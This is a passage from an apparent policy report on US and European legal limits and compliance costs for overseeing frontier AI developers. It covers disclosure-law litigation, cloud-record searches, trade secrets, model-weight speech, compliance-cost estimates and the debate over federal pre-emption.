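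The state might struggle to meet even intermediate scrutiny. The judges in the climate disclosure litigation had studies showing that disclosure changed behaviour, but SB 53's first year has produced little such evidence.

No company appears to have challenged SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act on free-speech grounds by early December 2026. A suit against the New York law would go to a different appeals court, the Second Circuit, which in 2001 applied the lenient test to labels on products containing mercury. Courts could therefore uphold disclosure duties in New York and strike down nearly identical ones in California.

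### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first big test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no size threshold and applies even to free services, so it reaches far beyond frontier developers.

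Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. It also accused California of targeting supposedly biased data to influence the opinions xAI's models express.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labour group that supported the bill, and saw nothing in the statute that would censor a model. He considered the summaries probably commercial speech because customers could use them to choose between models. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. Bernal also observed that xAI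 called the law vague for leaving "dataset" undefined, but used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

California's victory was narrow. Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny over the *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has rarely used outside misleading advertising, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The state may still have to prove that such general summaries help consumers. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, which would tell a customer with medical questions very little.

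The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question was fair, because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the law remained in force.

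Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned in July that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California, and one of its lawyers, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer that the state would probably win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, also sided with California. The climate ruling makes a broad win for xAI less likely, because the court has just let a factual disclosure duty stand. For the same reason, a win for California would do little to protect published risk assessments.

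### Searching cloud records

Customer checks by cloud providers raise a question under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a rule requiring hotel owners to keep a register of guests and show it to the police on demand, or face up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the duty to show the register because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment, but it left the duty to keep a register in place. It also said the police could use an administrative subpoena, a written demand that doesn't require evidence of a crime, if the owner could object first.

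A state can therefore probably require a cloud provider to record who rents large clusters and to hand over the records under a subpoena, but it probably cannot fine a provider for refusing to let inspectors read them on demand. The Court allows more intrusive inspection of "closely regulated" industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. A government could argue that computing for frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify. That argument would be easier to defend for a few very large clusters than for the whole cloud industry, where most customers, like most hotel guests, are harmless.

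*Patel* protected the business that held the records. The business's customers have a weaker claim, because people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, such as a bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that the government normally needs a warrant for such records, because they reveal so much about a person's life and nobody can realistically avoid creating them. The Court called its decision narrow and did not question the usual treatment of ordinary business records.

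No court appears to have applied these cases to AI computing, but they suggest roughly the following.

| Record held by a provider | What it reveals | What US officials would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, owners and chip-hours | Who could have trained a large model | A subpoena the provider can contest |
| Network traffic and chip use | Whether a job looks like training | Probably the same, if the customer is a company |
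| Customer's code, data and weights | Trade secrets and unpublished research | Probably a warrant in a criminal investigation |
| Users' questions and a model's answers | Illness, politics, relationships and private plans | Probably a warrant |

The table helps explain why monitoring inference is much more sensitive than monitoring training. An invoice for 10,000 chips reveals nothing about anyone's private life, but a month of someone's chatbot conversations may reveal more than a record of their phone's movements.

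Automatic reports of very large training runs have a precedent in banking. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions, but two justices in the majority warned that extending the rules significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions. If an AI reporting rule had a high compute threshold, ordinary users would fall far below it. Foreign customers abroad generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment, so extending customer checks to Americans, as Heim and colleagues wanted, would invite more legal challenges than the current rules do.

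### European data protection and chip locations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies. The names of a French start-up's directors and individual owners are personal data, and so are most users' conversations, but the number of chips the start-up rents is not. A provider needs a legal ground to process personal data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them.

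EU data protection law accepts a duty under EU or member state law as a ground for sharing personal data, but not a duty under American law. This creates a problem for the US chip rule of November 2026, which requires suppliers to find out who owns a foreign data centre's customers. A European data centre that passes on an individual owner's name needs another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the owner's interests, and a lawful way to send the data abroad.

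Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice indicate how far European legislators could go. In 2014 the court annulled a directive that made telecoms companies keep traffic and location data on practically everyone. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' owners to the general public. Customer checks that apply only to very large clusters, with records open only to a regulator, would avoid both faults. A duty to log every cloud customer's activity would have the same fault as the 2014 directive.

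Chip location data reveals far less about people than phone records do. A timed response typically places a chip within hundreds of kilometres, and a chip in a data centre stays in its rack whoever is using it. Officials learn which country a company keeps its hardware in. The privacy objection to location checks is therefore weak if they cover only data-centre chips and collect only the chip's identity and response time. It would be stronger if a rule covered powerful graphics cards in homes, or if the software also sent network addresses and hours of use, which might let an official work out when a particular researcher was at work.

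### Trade secrets and the price of confidentiality

A training method can be valuable because rivals don't know it, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when the agency was allowed to disclose the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each batch:

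- Before October 1972, the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, for which the government would owe compensation.
- After that, the law said openly how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto accepted those terms when it applied for approval, so it again had no claim.

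For AI, this means a government can set terms for future reports more easily than it can change the terms for reports it already holds. California promises to keep developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally confidential. If legislators later decided to publish summaries the state already held, a developer whose trade secrets were in them could demand compensation. Legislators who may want to publish reports should therefore say so before developers submit them.

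*Monsanto* has limits. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The lead judge reasoned that selling a lawful product was not a special benefit for which the state could demand a company's secrets. xAI compared its training data to ingredients at a hearing in February 2026, and AB 2013 also covers systems released since January 2022, long before the law existed. But AB 2013 requires a general description, whereas the Massachusetts law would have let the state reveal specific recipes. To win, xAI had to show that the information was a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal found its claim too abstract. The order criticised the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted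 in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Most disclosure laws avoid the problem by letting companies file secrets in confidence or redact them. Oregon publishes what drug companies report except for confidential trade secrets, and California's SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents. The company keeps its property and the state can still learn what it needs, but the public has to trust both. No California official has to approve a redaction before publication, so a developer can label an embarrassing passage a trade secret and wait for someone to object. An independent reviewer could check a sample of redactions against the full text. A law could also make redactions expire, for example after two years, when a training method may have lost much of its value to rivals.

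Trade-secret law already permits some disclosures that support oversight. Since 2016, a federal statute has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An AI company therefore can't use trade-secret law to punish an employee who gives the attorney general an unredacted safety report under those conditions.

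### Why algorithms and weights are harder to restrict than chips

Chips are goods, so an official can refuse an export licence for them without reviewing what anyone has written. An algorithm is usually an idea in a paper or in computer code, so a ban on publishing it is a ban on speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

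Courts gave clearer rulings on encryption. In the 1990s, officials required a licence to post some encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to reconsider the case. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

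Model weights fit these cases less well. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument, and people download them mainly to run the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code was speech but let the government regulate what the code did. A narrow restriction on weights that could help someone build a biological weapon might survive under that reasoning. A general licensing system would be harder to defend, because researchers also publish weights so that others can study a model and check claims about it. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. The state laws on frontier AI don't raise the question because they don't forbid anyone to publish a model, and the abandoned export rule of January 2025 covered only the weights of closed models.

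Controls on physical goods can also violate free speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Ordinary chip controls look very different, since chips have many uses and the controls apply regardless of a model's output. The comparison would be much closer if officials denied chips to a developer because they disliked its models' answers.

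### The fear that officials will abuse oversight

Caputo warns that the capacity to oversee AI can be "used for bad ends". One fear is surveillance of users. Another is that a government that controls a developer's chips, contracts or releases can use that control to punish the developer.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that fear in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),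 the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company had asked for a rehearing.

The case is only partial evidence about frontier AI oversight, because the Pentagon used powers over its suppliers, and a military has good reason to choose suppliers it trusts. But the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and every developer that maintains its models has that ability. The two rulings also show that a company can't be sure the courts will protect it, even when one judge has found retaliation.

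State regulators can abuse their powers too. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views on guns. New York's new frontier AI office is part of the same department.

The main reply, from Caputo, is that controls high in the supply chain avoid intruding on users, because officials can license chip exports or question a few large developers without reading anyone's conversations. This is a good answer on privacy but not on access, because when a control covers fewer companies, each decision matters more to the people who depend on their products. In June 2026, every customer lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a single letter.

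Several safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse. Heim and colleagues propose leaving most cloud records with the provider until an official has legal authority to see them, which would protect users from routine searches. A right to object before any penalty would satisfy *Patel*. Legislators could also limit what officials do with the information, such as by barring its use in tax or immigration cases. The US census has a similar rule, but Congress suspended it during the Second World War, and census officials then helped the government locate Japanese Americans. Because such limits can be lifted, they work best when officials collect little information.

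Independent review matters most for orders that block a release or cut off chips. A statute could require written reasons, let the company appeal quickly to a judge, and make an emergency order expire within days unless the judge extended it. If the reasons were classified, the judge could read them in private. Under such a statute, Anthropic could have contested the June directive promptly, and its customers would have had some idea how long the shutdown could last.

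## Compliance costs and who bears them

No government appears to have published an estimate of what the final versions of SB 53 or the RAISE Act cost a developer. Existing estimates cover earlier drafts or similar rules. Most put the cost of paperwork and testing between tens of thousands of dollars and about $1.5 million for each company or model. Delayed launches and lost chip sales can cost far more, but they mostly come from other kinds of oversight.

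### What the states pay

California's legislature estimated only what SB 53 would cost the state. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers also included in the bill, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee could not estimate the cost of whistleblower cases or lawsuits, but noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run.

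These figures are for the July version of the bill, which required incident reports to go to the attorney general and yearly audits from 2030. By September, legislators had dropped the audits and moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the old figures. They therefore don't include any costs for the Office of Emergency Services, which now runs the reporting system.

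California taxpayers bear the cost of administering the state's disclosure rules, while New York will charge developers. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large frontier developers will pay a proportional share of what the Department of Financial Services spends on administering their disclosure statements. If that came to $2 million a year, and the law covered only the two developers that CSIS counted, an equal split would cost each of them $1 million, which could exceed the cost of the paperwork.

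### Official hours and chatbot hours

Rinehart (2025) compared three official estimates of companies' costs under some related rules with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published the comparison in March 2025 as *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* Rinehart told each chatbot to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed in the first year and in later years.

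Two of the rules come from California privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data, and the other requires them to tell consumers about automated decisions and let them opt out. Together they could cover as many as 52,326 businesses, very few of which build frontier models. The third, a Commerce Department proposal under President Biden's AI order, would have required developers of very large models and owners of large clusters to report every quarter. The department's separate 2024 proposal for customer checks by cloud providers never took effect, so there is no record of its actual costs.

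| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Quarterly reports on large models and clusters | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

The gap was wider for later years. Officials estimated that the privacy risk assessment would take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while the estimates from Claude and Grok were 150 to 240 hours.

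The methods explain some of the difference. California's economists settled on 120 hours after talking to people in the industry, and assumed that later years would take 15 to 30 percent as much work as the first. The chatbots listed tasks and added up the hours. Claude's broad lists included staff training and technical evaluation. For the reporting rule, the department had estimated 5,000 hours in total for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided by 15. Dividing by five would have given 1,000 hours per company, which is close to Claude's answer.

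Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. There is good reason to doubt the officials' figures. Trade groups told the Commerce Department that an estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low, and the head of a crypto-payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm. But when the Government Accountability Office reviewed federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found both large overestimates and large underestimates. The chatbots' answers are also weak evidence of actual costs, because they were guesses about rules that no company had yet followed, and they differed by as much as a factor of four.

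Rinehart's ten-year totals of $4 billion to $7 billion are too unreliable to use. California's economists expected the risk assessments to cost all businesses together about $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which adds up to less than $800 million over a decade.

### Estimates for New York's bill and the EU's Code

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (June 2025) again used chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply, this time with the RAISE Act as it then stood. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This is the closest thing to a cost estimate for any of the state frontier laws.

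Claude's *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which has the same upper figure for later years, shows how rough these numbers are. It gives a total of 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year, but the tasks it lists add up to only 800 to 1,115. Of those hours, 260 to 360 are for outside audits and whistleblower protection, which the final act does not require. Without them, 540 to 755 hours remain. The analysis also gives no estimate for some duties in the final act, including the ownership statement.

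The EU's Code of Practice contains no cost estimate. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code says only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Interface, a think tank, reports that the drafters expected the Code's safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced a stricter set of duties that the European Parliament had proposed before the final Act. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. For a model at 10^26 FLOP, the costs were:

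- €644,000 for the developer's own tests
- €410,000 for outside evaluation
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management

The total of about €1.4 million is 0.07 percent of the €2 billion that The Future Society estimated a developer would have to invest in such a model. The percentage is low partly because the investment includes chips, which the developer can reuse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the cost of the training run alone at around $100 million, of which compliance would be roughly 1.5 percent. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its total excludes safety work that developers already did. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be a small part of a frontier developer's budget.

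### The 2021 dispute over the AI Act

Much higher figures still circulate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. Like *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), it also mentions costs of up to €400,000 for some systems. Both figures come from a 2021 argument over the first draft of the Act, which had no rules for general-purpose models.

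Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, helped the European Commission estimate the cost of the draft AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used those figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and a small business up to €400,000. Three of the CEPS researchers objected that the 17 percent added cost was the upper end for a high-risk system built by a company with no quality management system, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk.

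The Future Society's summary of the Commission's figures puts a quality management system at roughly €330,000, which is most of the €400,000. A company that already had one would not pay for it again. Later papers repeated the two maximum figures without these conditions. Neither figure measures the cost of overseeing a frontier developer.

### The same duties for a large firm and a small one

Suppose compliance takes 1,600 hours a year, the top of Rinehart's range for New York. Assume also that each hour costs $200, which is more than the $148 Rinehart gives for cybersecurity consultants, because lawyers would do some of the work. The yearly cost is then

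1,600 hours × $200 = $320,000

A company at the state laws' threshold of $500 million in revenue earns that amount in less than six hours, while one with $5 million in revenue needs more than three weeks. The table also shows the result with California's official hourly wage and with an outside audit at an assumed price of $500,000.

| Assumption | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $5 million |
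|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 hours at $56.40 | $90,000 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 1,600 hours at $200 | $320,000 | 0.06% | 6.4% |
| 1,600 hours at $200, plus the audit | $820,000 | 0.16% | 16.4% |

The small firm's share is a hundred times larger because the work depends very little on sales. A company needs a safety framework and a procedure for reporting incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

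In practice, the small firm would not owe most of these duties, because its revenue is far below the threshold. To be covered, it would have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, which would cost around $100 million, or twenty years of its revenue. Only a start-up with rich investors could afford that, and even it would owe only the lighter duties.

SB 53's sponsors therefore exaggerated slightly in telling legislators that it would not burden smaller companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, exaggerated much more when it warned of a "heavy administrative burden" for start-ups. The Chamber itself said that the draft it opposed applied only to developers that spent $100 million on computing, and a start-up that can spend that much can also afford $320,000 for compliance.

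### Costs beyond the paperwork

SB 53 does not require a developer to wait before releasing a model. A delay is more likely under the federal government's voluntary review, which can take up to 30 days. If a company expects a new model to bring in $500 million a year, a 30-day delay postpones about $41 million in revenue, or roughly 128 times the paperwork cost in the example. The company would still collect some of that money later, and some customers would pay for the older model in the meantime. No public study appears to have measured how long reviews have delayed launches. Customers bore part of the cost of the June 2026 shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they had to find another model or stop work.

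The evidence on lost chip exports is better. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, after the government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and none had shipped. American controls therefore do not explain all of Nvidia's missing sales in China.

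Audits of frontier developers have no established price. The Future Society guessed, based on interviews and other regulated industries, that evaluators in a mature market would charge €410,000 for outside evaluation. METR's reviews are free, so its donors in effect subsidise some of the richest firms in the world. If Illinois and the EU want more reviews as thorough as METR's, developers will probably have to pay for them.

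Critics also expect regulation to protect large companies from competition. European privacy law provides some evidence for this. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors in the week after enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation began. Websites tended to drop smaller vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. The state frontier laws are less likely to have this effect because they put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Chip controls are a bigger worry, since the November 2026 rule favours American cloud companies over their competitors in Southeast Asia.

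The burden of providers' checks may fall on cloud customers. A provider could raise its prices, ask for more documents, or turn away small foreign customers whose business does not justify the effort. These effects are plausible, but by early December the November rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time for useful data on prices or refusals.

Broader predictions are even harder to test. The AI Alliance campaigned against the RAISE Act, warning that the 2025 text would limit access to AI models, discourage research and slow the growth of AI jobs. Legislators rewrote the act before it took effect, so the warning can't be checked against results.

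### The push for a single federal rule

Many companies object less to any one state law than to the prospect of fifty different ones. Congress can prevent that through pre-emption, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in judging the three frontier laws.

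In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and on December 11 he issued an executive order. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also told the White House science office to recommend a law that would pre-empt conflicting state rules (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

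An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also used persuasion. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In its recommendations to Congress, published on March 20, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

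On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, the draft would have copied most of the states' disclosure duties into federal law and added to them. Large developers would have had to hire a licensed verifier every six months, while Illinois requires an audit once a year. The single federal rule could therefore have cost a large developer more than the state laws it replaced.

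The draft drew objections from both sides. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republican Representative Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the pre-emption clause to challenge state laws in court.

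Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. It also protects smaller companies differently than the state laws do. A developer would need a framework and a yearly audit only if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Continuous outside verification would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

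In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor pre-emption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the change. A floor would guarantee some protection in every state, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want, because California could still impose stricter ones.

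### How different the state laws really are

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. The example Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* comes from online safety, where some states require age checks but restrict the personal information a company needs to carry them out. This conflict is real, but the frontier laws do not cause it, and they mostly exempt the small businesses Schruers has in mind.

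Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a better case for concern. The libertarian group generally approves of SB 53 but fears that five or ten more states could each define a frontier model differently. One of its examples was an early version of New York's act, which covered some models that cost only $5 million to build. New York has since adopted California's definitions, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says should make compliance across states easier. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, goes further, describing the California, New York and Illinois laws as one coherent system, apparently coordinated on purpose.

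A developer can largely comply in all three states by writing one framework, meeting the shortest incident deadline and hiring an auditor for Illinois. In its breakdown of the New York bill, Claude estimates that publishing documents and sending them to the state would take 60 to 80 hours a year. If another state required only the same documents, complying there would add $12,000 to $16,000 a year at $200 an hour.

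Equivalence clauses could further reduce compliance costs. California can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, and Davis Polk explains that New York's new office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative. Illinois has a similar clause for audits. These clauses would let a developer file one federal report instead of three, without federal pre-emption of state law. But they depend on a federal rule that does not exist yet, and the states would decide whether it is good enough.

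The case for pre-emption will become stronger if states move from disclosure to safety standards, as California's November recommendations propose. States can share a document at almost no cost, but if each state required its own test, every additional outside evaluation of a large model would cost about €410,000 at The Future Society's price. The developer might also have to wait for the slowest state before releasing the model. Congress could solve this narrower problem by making states accept one another's test results, while leaving them free to add duties when a new danger appears. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill the White House opposed, said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and he thinks states must keep that freedom.
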